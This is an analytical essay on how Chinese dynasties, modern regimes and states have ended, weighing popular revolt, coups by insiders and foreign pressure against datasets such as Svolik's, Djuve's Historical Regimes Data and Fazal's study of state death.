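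### How China's dynasties ended

The table covers eleven major dynasties from Qin to Qing. "Main" marks the process that did most to end the dynasty, and "part" marks another process that contributed. A row with both is a mixed case.

| Dynasty and end | Overthrown by rebels | Usurped by a minister or general | Conquered from outside | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin, 206 BC | Main | | | The last ruler surrendered to Liu Bang |
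| Western Han, AD 9 | | Main | | The regent Wang Mang took the throne |
| Xin, 23 | Main | | | Rebels stormed the capital and killed Wang Mang |
| Eastern Han, 220 | Part | Main | | Cao Pi, a warlord's son, took the throne after decades of revolt and civil war |
| Jin, 420 | | Main | | General Liu Yu forced the last emperor to abdicate |
| Sui, 618 | Main | Part | | Revolts spread, guard officers killed the emperor, and a rebel general founded the Tang |
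| Tang, 907 | Part | Main | | Zhu Wen, a former rebel turned general, took the throne |
| Song, 1279 | | | Main | The Mongols conquered the south |
| Yuan, 1368 | Main | | | Zhu Yuanzhang's army drove out the court |
| Ming, 1644 | Main | | Part | Rebels took Beijing, then the Manchus took it from them |
| Qing, 1912 | Main | Part | | Provinces revolted, and General Yuan Shikai arranged the abdication |

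Revolt was the main cause of six of the eleven endings and contributed to two more. These dynasties ruled for about 1,900 years in all, so revolt ended roughly 0.3 dynasties per 100 years of rule.

Some of these cases could be classified differently. In the 870s Huang Chao, a salt trader who had failed the imperial examinations, led a revolt that captured the Tang capital. The court defeated him in 884 but never regained control of most provinces. Zhu Wen had been one of his commanders before he changed sides and became a Tang general. He deposed the last emperor in 907, so an insider ended the dynasty, but only after the revolt had destroyed most of its power. The Qing case is doubtful because soldiers started the uprising of 1911, and a strict definition of revolt would exclude them because they belonged to the state.

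The choice of dynasties matters even more. The table leaves out the smaller kingdoms that ruled parts of China when it was divided. None of the four Southern Dynasties (420–589) or the Five Dynasties (907–960) fell mainly to a popular revolt. Ministers or generals took over six of the nine, and rival states conquered the other three. Adding these nine would cut the share that fell to revolt from six in eleven to six in twenty. Revolt therefore mainly threatened dynasties that ruled a large, unified China.

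### The fall of the Ming

The Ming state was short of money long before it faced a serious revolt. Military costs rose from 64% of government spending in the 1550s and 1560s to 76% in the 1570s and 1580s. In 1618 the Manchus, a people from the northeast, declared war, and the government imposed a new tax to pay for it.

A drought began in the northwest in 1627. Chen, Su and colleagues mapped it year by year in *The spatio-temporal evolution of the Chongzhen drought (1627–1644) in China* (2024), using 1,802 drought records and 1,977 famine records from historical documents. The drought spread to the north, and in 1640 it reached 367 counties and dried up parts of the Yellow River. Differences in drought severity accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in famine. That figure may be somewhat too high, because districts with diligent chroniclers would have left more records of both.

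Drought did not always lead to famine. In the region between the Yangtze and Huai rivers, severe droughts in 1629, 1632 and 1636 did not cause peaks in famine. Officials there handed out grain from public stores and cut taxes, and private donors helped. These measures failed only in the much worse drought of 1640 and 1641. Elsewhere the government had less to give, partly because the Manchu war was using up money that could have paid for relief.

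Hungry people in the northwest joined rebel bands. One rebel leader, Li Zicheng, had by most accounts lost his job at a government postal station when the state cut costs. Ming armies nearly destroyed the rebels in 1633 and again in 1638, but the rebels kept gaining recruits because of famine. According to The China Project's *A death on Coal Hill* (2022), the government lacked the resources to end the rebellions for good.

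The Ming government imposed another tax in 1637 to pay for suppressing the revolts, and a third in 1639 to train new troops. By then, Chen and colleagues report, the extra taxes brought in more than the regular revenue of a normal year. They fell on people who were already short of food, and so gave more people a reason to join the revolts.

Li moved into the famine-stricken province of Henan, took the city of Luoyang in 1641 and captured Xi'an in 1643. When he reached Beijing in April 1644, the garrison was hungry and unpaid, and the best remaining Ming troops were guarding the Manchu frontier. Less than 24 hours after the rebels broke through the inner defences, the Chongzhen emperor hanged himself on a hill behind the palace, as Shi recounts in *Did volcanic eruptions ruin China’s Ming dynasty and undermine the Qing?*

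Li held Beijing for about six weeks. Wu Sangui, the Ming general on the frontier, joined forces with the Manchus, who defeated Li and made Beijing the capital of their Qing dynasty. Members of the Ming family held out in the south until Wu captured and executed the last serious claimant in 1662. Whether the Ming fell to revolt or to foreign conquest therefore depends on whether historians date its end to 1644, when Li took Beijing, or to 1662.

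### Volcanoes and 68 collapses

One well-documented collapse cannot show that hardship regularly brought dynasties down. In *Volcanic climate impacts can act as ultimate and proximate causes*, Gao, Ludlow and colleagues (2021) looked for a general pattern by examining whether dynasties tended to fall soon after volcanic eruptions. Large eruptions put sulphate into the atmosphere, which cools the land and can weaken the summer monsoon that Chinese farmers depended on. No emperor could cause or prevent an eruption, so if collapses tended to follow eruptions, the weather probably contributed to them.

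The researchers consulted 56 reference works and used the most commonly cited date for the end of each of 68 dynasties in the first two millennia AD. They took the dates of 156 eruptions from sulphate in ice from Greenland and Antarctica. They then counted the eruptions from ten years before each collapse to two years after it. The two years after the collapse allow for errors in dating the ice.

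At least one eruption fell in this window for 62 of the 68 collapses. Eruptions were common enough that, if they had occurred at random, about 65% of all 13-year windows would have contained one, which would give about 44 matches. To test whether chance could explain the excess, Gao and colleagues gave the 68 collapses random dates across the centuries 10,000 times and counted the eruptions near them each time. The real dates had more eruptions nearby than almost all of the random sets (p = 0.0005). Shorter windows also gave significant results, while eruptions more than ten years before a collapse seemed to make no difference.

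For the 25 collapses after 850, Gao and colleagues also had a yearly count of wars, which they used as a rough measure of existing trouble. Dynasties that fell after less volcanic activity had usually been through more war beforehand (a rank correlation of −0.41). The Yuan fell with no volcanic shock, after the most warfare of the 25. Gao and colleagues conclude that a small shock could bring down a dynasty already in trouble, and a large one could bring down a fairly stable dynasty. The pattern fits this, but it would also appear if the effects of war and bad weather simply added together, because a dynasty with little of either would seldom fall and so would seldom be in the sample.

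The study has other weaknesses. Forty-four of the 68 collapses have at least one alternative date, and the list includes many regional kingdoms and short-lived usurpers. No dynasty fell soon after some of the largest eruptions, including Samalas in 1257, Huaynaputina in 1600 and Tambora in 1815. Fan Ka Wai, a historian quoted in Eos' *Did volcanoes accelerate the fall of Chinese dynasties*, doubts that every eruption affected a dynasty's fall. Büntgen (2026), reviewing research on volcanoes and society, notes that climate science has been hard to integrate with history.

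Even in the Ming case, the large eruption of Mount Parker in the Philippines cannot have started the revolts, which were already more than ten years old when it took place in 1640 or 1641. The drought was also at or near its worst by then. *One Drought and One Volcanic Eruption Influenced the History of China* proposes that a natural drought began in 1637 and that the eruption intensified and prolonged it.

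The 68 collapses include usurpations and conquests as well as revolts. Bad harvests could contribute to any of these, since they could also leave generals unpaid or push herders on the northern grasslands to invade. The study is therefore good evidence that hardship helped end dynasties, but much weaker evidence that popular revolt did.

### Hunger, ambition and debt

Peasants were often hungry but seldom overthrew a dynasty. Structural-demographic theory is an attempt to explain why revolts succeed at some times and fail at others. The sociologist Jack Goldstone set it out in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), where he asked why England, the Ottoman Empire and Ming China all broke down in the seventeenth century.

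Goldstone's explanation of revolt starts with population growth. When population grows faster than food production, prices rise and wages buy less. Governments run short of money because prices also rise faster than tax revenue. More sons of landowners and officials survive to adulthood and compete for a limited number of government posts. Those who miss out have the education and contacts to organise a revolt, and hungry labourers can join them in large numbers.

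The scientist Peter Turchin later turned this into a political stress index with three factors:

**Political stress = popular distress × surplus elites × state insolvency**

- **Popular distress** rises when wages fall relative to average income, when more people live in cities, and when more of the population is in its twenties.
- **Surplus elites** is the number of elite members per government post, divided by the average elite income relative to everyone's income.
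- **State insolvency** is public debt as a share of the economy, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

Suppose that all three factors start at 1 in some base year and conditions then get worse.

| Factor | Changes since the base year | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Popular distress | Relative wages fall by 20% (× 1.25), and the urban share rises from 10% to 12% (× 1.2) | 1.5 |
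| Surplus elites | Elite members per post rise by half (× 1.5), and relative elite income falls by a quarter (× 1.33) | 2.0 |
| State insolvency | Debt rises from 50% to 75% of the economy (× 1.5), and distrust rises from 30% to 40% (× 1.33) | 2.0 |
| Political stress | 1.5 × 2.0 × 2.0 | 6.0 |

None of the factors has more than doubled, but political stress has risen sixfold. If the government found enough posts for its surplus elites to bring the elite factor back to 1, stress would fall by half, to 3, even if wages stayed low. Multiplying the factors reflects the idea that hungry people without leaders, or ambitious men without followers, are not much of a threat. But this is an assumption, and adding the factors might fit the history just as well. An index of 6 does not mean that revolt is six times as likely.

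Several Chinese revolts fit the theory. Huang Chao had failed the imperial examinations, and Li Zicheng's chief adviser, Niu Jinxing, held a provincial degree but had lost his standing after a legal dispute. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping Rebellion against the Qing from 1850 to 1864, had failed the examinations four times. His revolt was among the deadliest wars in history, but the dynasty survived because provincial officials and landowners raised armies to defend it. If the theory is right, a revolt needs support from part of the elite to succeed, so elites help cause even the collapses that seem most clearly due to popular revolt.

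### What CrisisDB can show

Seshat, a databank of world history that Turchin helped to found, has compiled CrisisDB to test such ideas on many societies. It has 169 records of past crises, each coded for consequences such as uprising, civil war, foreign conquest, and the deposition or assassination of a ruler. In his 2023 book *End Times*, Turchin summarised roughly the first hundred. About three-quarters ended in revolution, civil war or both, assassins killed a ruler in 40%, and the state was conquered or broke up in about 60%.

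These percentages describe societies that historians already regard as having been in crisis. Testing whether social pressure causes revolts also requires data on periods when pressure was high but little happened, and historians write less about those periods. Turchin discusses some countries that avoided revolution, such as Britain in the early nineteenth century, but these cases are too few to establish how often high pressure passes without a collapse.

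The individual records also contain many gaps. Of the first nine, six list the ruler's deposition as "unknown" and three as "absent" or probably absent. Six list conquest as absent or probably absent and three as unknown, and only one record suggests a civil war. Seven of the nine concern societies in the Americas before European contact, where written evidence is scarce, so these proportions are weak evidence about the whole database.

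How researchers treat gaps in the evidence can decide their results. In 2021 Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the findings of an earlier Seshat study, on religion and the growth of complex societies, depended on treating missing information about religious beliefs as evidence that the beliefs were absent. The Seshat researchers retracted the study. A group of historians had also objected that research assistants made many of the coding decisions with too little help from specialists. Both criticisms concern the religion study, but the same difficulty arises in CrisisDB wherever evidence is missing.

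The record for the end of the Western Han has a different problem. Seshat marks uprisings as present because nobles and others rebelled against Wang Mang while he was regent. It marks deposition as absent, although he poisoned one emperor and took the throne from the infant who followed. The uprisings failed, and they were directed at Wang Mang rather than the dynasty. Anyone who simply counted crises with uprisings would still count this one as evidence that revolts bring dynasties down.

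### Why other counts find so few revolts

Revolt was the main cause of the fall of six of the eleven Chinese dynasties. By contrast, uprisings removed only 32 of the 303 modern dictators in Svolik's tally, and Kokkonen and Sundell found that peasants and townspeople almost never deposed a European monarch before 1800. Much of the difference comes from counting dynasties instead of rulers. The eleven dynasties had well over 100 emperors between them, so revolt was rare in China too when measured by reigns.

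But some of the difference between China and Europe is probably real. European peasants rebelled often, as in France in 1358, England in 1381 and the German lands in 1524–25, but nobles with their own soldiers and castles usually crushed them. Late imperial China had no comparable class of armed nobles, so if the emperor's army failed, there was less to stop a rebel from reaching the capital.

Chinese rebels also had a better chance than European ones of being accepted as rulers. Under the doctrine of the Mandate of Heaven, a dynasty that failed its people lost its divine right to rule, and droughts and strange sights in the sky could serve as proof. A rebel who won could claim that heaven had chosen him, whatever his birth. Gao and colleagues find that warfare fell quickly after most collapses, which they take as a sign that people accepted new dynasties readily. In Europe, a king normally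 needed royal blood, so a victorious peasant would have had no claim to the crown. Rebels there needed a royal candidate, and they usually had to work with part of the elite to find one.

### When a revolt ends in a coup

Modern tallies also hide some revolts, because they usually record a coup when generals remove a ruler whom protesters have weakened.

In *Revolutions and the Military*, Koehler and Albrecht (2019) identified 77 mass uprisings against undemocratic governments between 1945 and 2014. To qualify, protests had to involve more than 50,000 people or 3% of the population, include more than one social group, target the ruler and normally last at least a week. The armed forces staged coups during 22 of these uprisings, and all 22 coups succeeded, whereas only about half of all coup attempts do. The definition may partly explain the difference, because Koehler and Albrecht describe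 a coup as a takeover of power, which makes failed attempts easy to overlook.

They argue that these coups usually come from the top of the army. Senior officers have a lot to lose if a revolution overthrows the whole regime, and they may be able to save most of it by removing the ruler. Junior officers and ordinary soldiers may refuse to shoot at crowds, which makes defending him riskier. The crisis also makes plotting easier. Commanders who would normally arouse suspicion by meeting in private now have a good reason to meet every day, and can learn what the others would do.

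In Egypt, mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on 25 January 2011. On 11 February his vice-president announced that Mubarak had resigned and handed power to the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces. Koehler and Albrecht count this as a coup, because the council's members had come to agree that he should go. Most Egyptians who had been in Tahrir Square would call it a revolution. Both descriptions seem right, since the generals had served Mubarak for decades and would probably not have moved against him that month without the crowds. Two years later, after another wave of mass protest, the army removed his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi. Its commander, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, later became president, so the 2011 revolt did not end the army's rule.

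Koehler and Albrecht's list of coups even includes the fall of Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu, which Svolik counts as a popular uprising.

These cases are too few to overturn Svolik's result. Even if all 22 coups were among his 205 insider removals, counting them as revolts from below would cut the insiders' share from 68% to 60% and raise the combined share of uprisings and public pressure from 20% to 28%. The real change would be smaller, because at least three of the coups happened after his data end. But the 22 include only coups during very large uprisings, and smaller protests may have prompted others.

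The figures can also leave out revolts that lead a ruler to resign. In East Germany in 1989, Erich Honecker's colleagues in the party leadership voted to remove him as protests grew, and he voted for his own dismissal to keep the decision unanimous. In Algeria in 2019, weeks of huge demonstrations led the army to call for President Abdelaziz Bouteflika to be declared unfit for office, and he stepped down the next day. *Going, going, gone?*, by Gleditsch, Olar and Radean, compares looking for a single cause in such cases to recording a cause of death on a medical certificate, which doctors often disagree about.

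Using data on leaders and campaigns from 1945 to 2006, Gleditsch and colleagues find that leaders were more likely to leave office, by any route, while facing a mass campaign. The risk was generally higher during nonviolent campaigns than violent ones, and during larger campaigns than smaller ones. Ne Win ruled Burma for decades despite armed rebellions in its border regions, then resigned in 1988 during a largely peaceful uprising in the cities. A strike in the capital can stop the government from working and worry its members, which a guerrilla war in a remote region may not do.

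The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of protest from the effect of the weakness that encourages it. People are more likely to protest when a ruler already looks vulnerable, and some of the leaders who fell during campaigns would have fallen anyway. Gleditsch and colleagues partly address this by comparing similar cases with and without a campaign. They also cite earlier research that found popular dissent made coup attempts more likely but not more successful. That is hard to reconcile with Koehler and Albrecht's 22 out of 22. Both findings could be true if ordinary protests tempt officers into badly prepared coups while the largest uprisings leave a ruler with nobody willing to defend him.

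### Governments that fell to protest in 2025

Madagascar's president, Andry Rajoelina, fell in much the same way as Mubarak. Young people began protesting on 25 September 2025 over water shortages and power cuts. Rajoelina dismissed his government, but the protests continued, and on 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, an elite army unit, refused to shoot at the crowds and joined them. The president fled. On 14 October parliament voted to impeach him, and the unit's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that the army was taking power. CAPSAT had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, during earlier protests.

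The overthrow of Madagascar's president is rightly listed as a coup, but most of the reason for it lies in events before 11 October. Protesters had already made him hard to defend by the time soldiers decided who would replace him.

In Nepal the army left the government to civilians. On 8 September 2025, police killed at least 19 people during protests against corruption and a ban on social media. Crowds burned the parliament building the next day, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army sent troops into the streets and helped broker talks, and on 12 September the president appointed a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, to lead an interim government until new elections. Bulgaria's government resigned in December 2025 after mass protests over its budget and corruption, and the army played no part.

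Protest brought down the governments of Nepal, Bulgaria and Madagascar within four months. Soldiers took power only in Madagascar, so a dataset of coups would leave out the other two. A count of fallen dictators would also omit Nepal and Bulgaria, because both were democracies, and both kept their constitutions.

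## The view that foreign pressure lies behind endings from inside

Li Zicheng's recruits came from districts that were paying extra taxes for a war against the Manchus, so a foreign enemy helped cause the revolt that took Beijing in 1644. Scholars have traced many other coups and revolutions to a foreign war, a foreign sponsor or the loss of a foreign protector. They accept that soldiers, ministers or crowds at home usually remove the ruler. But most lists of how rulers fell record only that last step, and so may overstate the danger from inside.

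### War and three great revolutions

The sociologist Theda Skocpol made the most influential case for this view in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), which compares the revolutions that began in France in 1789, China in 1911 and Russia in 1917. Each country's monarchy was competing with richer or better-organised states, and its government eventually collapsed under the strain. Peasants had rebelled and lost many times before, but now the state could no longer stop them.

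France had borrowed heavily to fight Britain in the American War of Independence. By 1788 debt payments made up about half of royal spending. When the king's ministers tried to tax the nobility, an assembly of notables and the high courts resisted. Louis XVI had to summon the Estates-General, a national assembly that had not met since 1614, and he lost control of events within weeks of its opening.

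In China, the Qing lost a war to Japan in 1895 and had to pay foreign powers a huge indemnity after 1901. They responded by creating a modern army and provincial assemblies, and both turned against them in 1911. Russia's army had been losing to Germany for more than two years when the capital's garrison joined the protesters in 1917. The tsar had survived a revolution in 1905, after a defeat by Japan, because most of his army stayed loyal.

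The link to foreign pressure is weaker in some of these cases. France was on the winning side in the American Revolutionary War, and the Qing fell 16 years after their defeat by Japan. Most large states had a dangerous rival or an expensive war in their recent past, so almost any revolution can be linked to one.

Skocpol partly met this objection by looking at countries that faced similar pressure but had no social revolution. Prussia's monarchy survived a crushing defeat by Napoleon in 1806 and reformed itself. In Japan, after American warships forced the country to open its ports, samurai from outlying domains overthrew the shogun in 1868 without a peasant revolution. Skocpol thought landowners in both countries had less power to block the state than those in France or China. In her account, foreign pressure started the crisis, but its outcome depended heavily on domestic politics.

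### What a lost war does to a government

Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller (1992), in *War and the Fate of Regimes*, tested the link between war and regime change on every country that took part in an international war between 1816 and 1975. They counted only violent changes of regime started by people inside the country, which excludes governments that a victorious enemy replaced. Such changes were related to whether the country had started the war or been its target, whether it won, and how heavy its losses were. This is good evidence that some internal endings have external causes, though it does not establish how many.

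*Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) estimates how defeat in war affected the risk of leaving office for 2,130 leaders between 1919 and 2003. It separates regular exits, such as election defeats and retirements, from irregular ones, such as coups, revolts and assassinations. Defeat had no significant effect on the risk of a regular exit, but it greatly increased the risk of an irregular one.

The table gives his estimates for leaders who had taken power irregularly. The leaders in the "lost war" columns started and lost a war in their first year. A mixed regime is between democracy and autocracy.

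| Chance of irregular removal within | Mixed regime, at peace | Mixed regime, lost war | Presidential democracy, at peace | Presidential democracy, lost war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% | 37% | 6% | 15% |
| 3 years | 25% | 54% | 11% | 24% |
| 5 years | 33% | 62% | 15% | 29% |

Goemans gives several reasons why soldiers turn on a defeated leader. Officers who fought badly expect their careers to suffer when the army is reorganised, and a peace treaty may limit the army's size and weapons. A coup gives them a chance to prevent both. Because defeat is public, it can also help plotters coordinate, as a radio broadcast does during a coup.

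In 1922, after Turkish forces had routed the Greek army in Anatolia, rebel officers forced King Constantine I of Greece to abdicate and had several of his former ministers shot. Bolivia's generals arrested President Daniel Salamanca in 1934, while the country was losing the Chaco War to Paraguay. Officers overthrew his successor, José Luis Tejada Sorzano, in 1936. In a tally, all three would count as rulers removed by insiders.

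Using Goemans's estimates as evidence about insiders has two problems. First, he counts removals by foreign armies as irregular exits, so part of the extra danger comes from the victors. Second, rulers already in trouble may be more willing to start wars. Goemans points out that a leader who expects to be overthrown anyway has less to lose from a defeat and can use a war to send disloyal officers to the front. He found that leaders who started conflicts had a lower risk of irregular removal, unless they went on to lose a war.

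Argentina's war over the Falkland Islands shows how hard it is to tell whether foreign pressure weakens a regime or results from its weakness. General Leopoldo Galtieri's junta faced a failing economy and street protests when it invaded the islands in April 1982, and Goemans lists the war among those that leaders began to forestall a coup. Britain won in June. Galtieri's fellow generals forced him out within days, and the military gave up power the following year. The defeat surely hastened the regime's end, but the junta might not have gone to war if it had been secure.

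### Coups with a foreign sponsor

A foreign government can also pay, arm or encourage people who want to remove their ruler. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke catalogued American attempts to do this during the Cold War in her 2018 book *Covert Regime Change*. She found 64 covert attempts and six overt ones between 1947 and 1989, according to *Roundtable 13-3*, a set of reviews of the book (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021). The methods included assassination, support for coups and dissident groups, and secret help for candidates in elections. Only 39% of the covert attempts replaced the targeted leader.

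That comes to about 25 leaders in 43 years. Powell and Thyne list 227 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so even if all 25 had fallen to coups, the United States would have sponsored only about one in nine. The share would be higher for the Cold War years alone, and higher again if it included coups sponsored by the Soviet Union, France and others. Still, foreign sponsors could be behind most coups only if a very large number of operations remain unknown.

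Sponsors also depended on opposition that already existed. O'Rourke argues that the United States tried to replace a government only when the two had a lasting policy conflict and a plausible domestic alternative existed. In 1963 American officials let South Vietnam's generals know that they would not oppose a coup against President Ngo Dinh Diem, and the generals overthrew and killed him in November. But paratroopers had tried to overthrow Diem in 1960, and two of his own pilots had bombed his palace in 1962. American approval probably affected when he fell and who replaced him, but it is less clear that he would have survived without it.

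Failed operations may have done damage that counts of coups leave out. Countries that the United States had targeted were more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing in the following years, especially if the original government survived. This is probably partly because the United States chose countries that were already unstable.

A ruler who relies on a foreign protector can fall when the protector leaves. *Civil War Termination* (2013) examined 30 randomly selected civil wars and found that they commonly ended because one side had gained or lost foreign support. Syria's Bashar al-Assad held out against rebels for years with Russian air support and fighters from Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. By late 2024, Russia was tied down in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. The rebels took Damascus that December, less than two weeks after starting their offensive.

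Much the same is true of the communist governments of Eastern Europe. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in East Germany in 1953 but stayed in their barracks during the protests of 1989. The crowds and the party leaders who gave way to them were East German, but it is hard to imagine the same outcome if Moscow had been willing to shoot. This seems to me the most convincing evidence for the foreign-pressure view, because the same regime faced mass protest both with and without Soviet military support.

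### Removal by a foreign state

Foreign states sometimes remove a ruler themselves. This happened to 43 of the leaders in Goemans's data, or 8 to 9% of all those who lost office irregularly. (His two totals for irregular removals differ slightly.)

Foreign attacks removed two rulers in early 2026. On 3 January, American forces attacked Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. He had survived a 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, and his security forces had crushed mass protests weeks before his death. In March, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader picked his son Mojtaba to succeed him.

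Neither attack immediately ended the regime. In both countries, people from the old leadership took over under the existing institutions, much as they do after a reshuffling coup. A foreign power can kill or capture a ruler in a day, but replacing the institutions that put him in power usually takes an occupying army or a strong domestic opposition.

Some removals by foreign powers also began with trouble at home. Idi Amin fell to the Tanzanian army in 1979, but the war had started the year before, when he sent troops across the border to chase mutinous soldiers. Goemans cites contemporaries who agreed that Amin's main aim was to deal with this threat from his military.

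Conquest can end the state as well as its ruler. Fazal's *State Death* studies two centuries of invasion and occupation and finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most likely to disappear. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of study notes on Fazal's 2004 article, reports that she counted 50 deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, most of them violent. Student notes are a weak source for exact figures, so roughly a quarter of states is a safer estimate.

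Violent deaths of states became very rare after 1945. North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 is a probable exception. *what's the difference?* (2022) quotes Fazal as finding that voluntary mergers, as in Germany and Yemen, and voluntary break-ups, as in Czechoslovakia, now far outnumber violent deaths. She attributes the decline in violent deaths to a norm against conquest that the United States has supported and sometimes enforced, as when it led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Nuclear weapons and alliances may also have helped.

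### Endings without a foreign threat

Coups that ended regimes were especially common in the 1960s and 1970s, even though conquest had become rarer by then. If fear of conquest lay behind most endings from inside, they should have become rarer too. Dahomey, now Benin, had at least five successful coups between 1963 and 1972 without fighting a foreign war. Cold War sponsorship explains some of the coups of those decades, but probably a minority.

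Older evidence raises the same difficulty. Foreigners rarely deposed European monarchs between 1000 and 1800, while domestic opponents removed about a third of them, and wars of succession often followed a king's natural death. Kokkonen and Sundell accounted for foreign threats when they tested the effect of primogeniture, but they used a crude measure, the number of a state's monarchs deposed by foreigners in each century. A kingdom that repelled constant attacks would therefore look safe.

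The timing of regime breakdowns partly supports both sides. Djuve and colleagues find that between 1% and 5% of regimes broke down in a typical year from 1880 to the First World War. In the years just after each world war, the figure rose to nearly 20%. That fits the foreign-pressure view, although the victors replaced some of those governments. But about 20% of regimes also broke down in 1848, when Europe's great powers had not fought a general war for more than thirty years. News of the revolution in Paris helped to set off revolts elsewhere, so the cause was partly foreign, though not military pressure.

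A better test would be to check whether internal endings are more common after lost wars than chance would predict. Suppose historians find 200 internal endings in 10,000 regime-years, and 500 of those years, or 5%, fall within two years of a defeat. If defeat made no difference, about ten of the endings should fall in those years. Fifteen would be weak evidence of a link, since chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in twelve, but thirty would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

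Even then, defeat would explain only about 20 of the 200 endings, because ten of the thirty would probably have happened anyway. If lost wars are uncommon, defeat can triple a regime's risk and still account for only a tenth of internal endings. The studies by Goemans and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues support the claim that defeat makes a violent ending more likely, but they give much less support to the stronger claim that foreign pressure lies behind most endings from inside.

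The test would also have to compare countries that lost wars with others that had been equally unstable beforehand. Otherwise the war would appear to have caused the fall of governments like Galtieri's, which were already in danger when they chose to fight.

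## How much of the mortality came from inside

Foreign pressure may have contributed to many coups and revolts, but counts of endings usually record only who carried out the last step. The largest such count for regimes is the Historical Regimes Data, in which Djuve and colleagues cover more than 2,000 regimes from 1789 to 2016 in 197 polities, including colonies and semi-autonomous territories. They sort the regimes into 14 categories, 13 for different ways of ending and one for regimes that still existed.

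### How regimes ended

*Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig) attributes roughly 50% of regime endings to coups and foreign interventions and only 5% to popular revolts. *Mass Mobilization and Incumbent-led Regime Changes* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) reports that leaders already in power guided about 35%. That leaves about 10% for all other causes.

| Who mainly ended the regime | Categories in the data | Share of endings |
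|---|---|---|
| Soldiers or other elites | Military coup, coup by another group | 22–35% |
| The sitting leaders | Self-coup, guided liberalisation, other guided change | About 35% |
| The wider population | Popular uprising | About 5% |
| Foreigners | Defeat in a war between states, other foreign intervention | 15–28% |
| Others | Civil war, assassination, natural death, unguided liberalisation, other process | About 10% |

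The ranges for coups and foreign action are estimates based on a chart in which Djuve and colleagues rank the categories by size. Defeat in war ended more regimes than the roughly 170 that still existed in 2016, so it accounts for at least about 10% of endings. It was less common than guided liberalisation, which was less common than other guided changes. Those two categories together make up at most 35% of endings, so defeat in war accounts for at most half of that, or 17.5%. Other foreign interventions ended more regimes than uprisings did but fewer than 170, which puts them between 5% and 10%.

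Together, these limits imply that foreigners account for between 15% and 28% of endings, and coups for the rest of the 50%. The 50% almost certainly includes defeats in war, because coups and other interventions alone could hardly exceed 45%. On these figures, between 72% and 85% of endings came mainly from inside.

Many of the regime changes that leaders guided were peaceful, including Charles de Gaulle's founding of the Fifth Republic in France and Spain's transition after Franco's death. Giving women the vote also counts as the end of a regime if the country already held genuine elections, and a change in a monarchy's rules of succession can count too. Other leaders used guided change to take more power, as Alexander Lukashenko did in Belarus with his constitutional amendments of 1996. *Regime Transitions Revisited* (Djuve 2021) reports that incumbents have led more than half of all regime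 changes since the mid-1990s.

Leaving out guided changes gives a better idea of how often somebody forced a regime out. Foreigners brought about 15% to 28% of all endings, which is 23% to 42% of the 65% that remain. Among Svolik's dictators, the foreign share was only 5%. Part of the difference comes from the dates, since the Historical Regimes Data cover the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars, while Svolik's data start in 1946.

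A leader's natural death was the rarest way for a regime to end. The timeline for China shows one case, almost certainly the death of Yuan Shikai in 1916, shortly after he abandoned his attempt to become emperor. This rarity fits the finding that most post-war dictatorships survived their rulers' deaths. But the data have no category for a succession crisis. The coders would probably record a civil war if a king died and his sons fought over the throne, and a coup if courtiers seized power before he died.

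### Comparing the counts

The table sets the main counts side by side. Its percentages refer to different wholes, so they cannot be averaged.

| Source | Unit and period | Denominator | Insiders | Revolt | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svolik | Dictators, 1946–2008 | 303 forced exits | 68% | 11%, or 20% with public pressure to democratise | 5% |
| Kokkonen and Sundell | European monarchs, 1000–1800 | 961 reigns | About 35% | Almost none | Few |
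| Major Chinese dynasties | Dynasties, 221 BC–1912 | 11 endings | 36% | 55% | 9% |
| Djuve and colleagues | Regimes, 1789–2016 | About 1,800 endings | 57–70%, including guided changes | About 5% | 15–28% |
| Fazal | States, 1816–2003 | 202 states | No separate figure | No separate figure | Most of about 50 deaths |

Of the dictators' 303 forced exits, 16 were foreign interventions. The other 287, or 95%, include uprisings, public pressure and assassinations as well as coups, so 95% is not the share removed by insiders. Some of the coups also had foreign sponsors.

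Domestic opponents deposed about 332 of the 961 monarchs, or 35%. The total of 961 includes monarchs who died of natural causes, whereas Svolik's total of 303 does not.

The two figures are therefore closer than they look. If foreigners deposed 30 of the 961 monarchs, there would be 362 forced exits, and domestic opponents would account for 92% of them. The split is similar in Goemans's data on leaders of all kinds between 1919 and 2003, where foreign states carried out only 8 to 9% of irregular removals.

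### Why the answer depends on the unit

Foreigners removed a small share of the leaders who lost power by force, but they ended a larger share of the regimes and most of the states that fell violently. A bodyguard or a minister can get close enough to a ruler to remove him, which few foreign governments can do without an invasion. Ending a state usually takes an army that can occupy it. Insiders who seize a state also tend to want to rule it, so they have little reason to abolish it.

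Fazal's definition of state death sharpens the contrast. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, so a violent death in her data is almost by definition a conquest or occupation. A coup would count as a state death only if the plotters then handed the country to another state.

The murder of Tsar Paul I of Russia shows how one event can appear in some counts and not in others. Officers killed him in March 1801, and his son Alexander took the throne. These insiders ended a reign and, according to Djuve and colleagues, a regime that had begun in 1762. But the Romanov dynasty ruled until 1917, and the Russian state also survived the murder.

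Counting the wrong events as the end of a regime can distort estimates of how long autocracies last. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) calculate that treating every change of leader as a change of regime understates autocracies' stability by about 50%, while counting only transitions to democracy overstates their survival by 100%. If autocratic regimes last 20 years on average, they would seem to last about 10 by the first method and 40 by the second.

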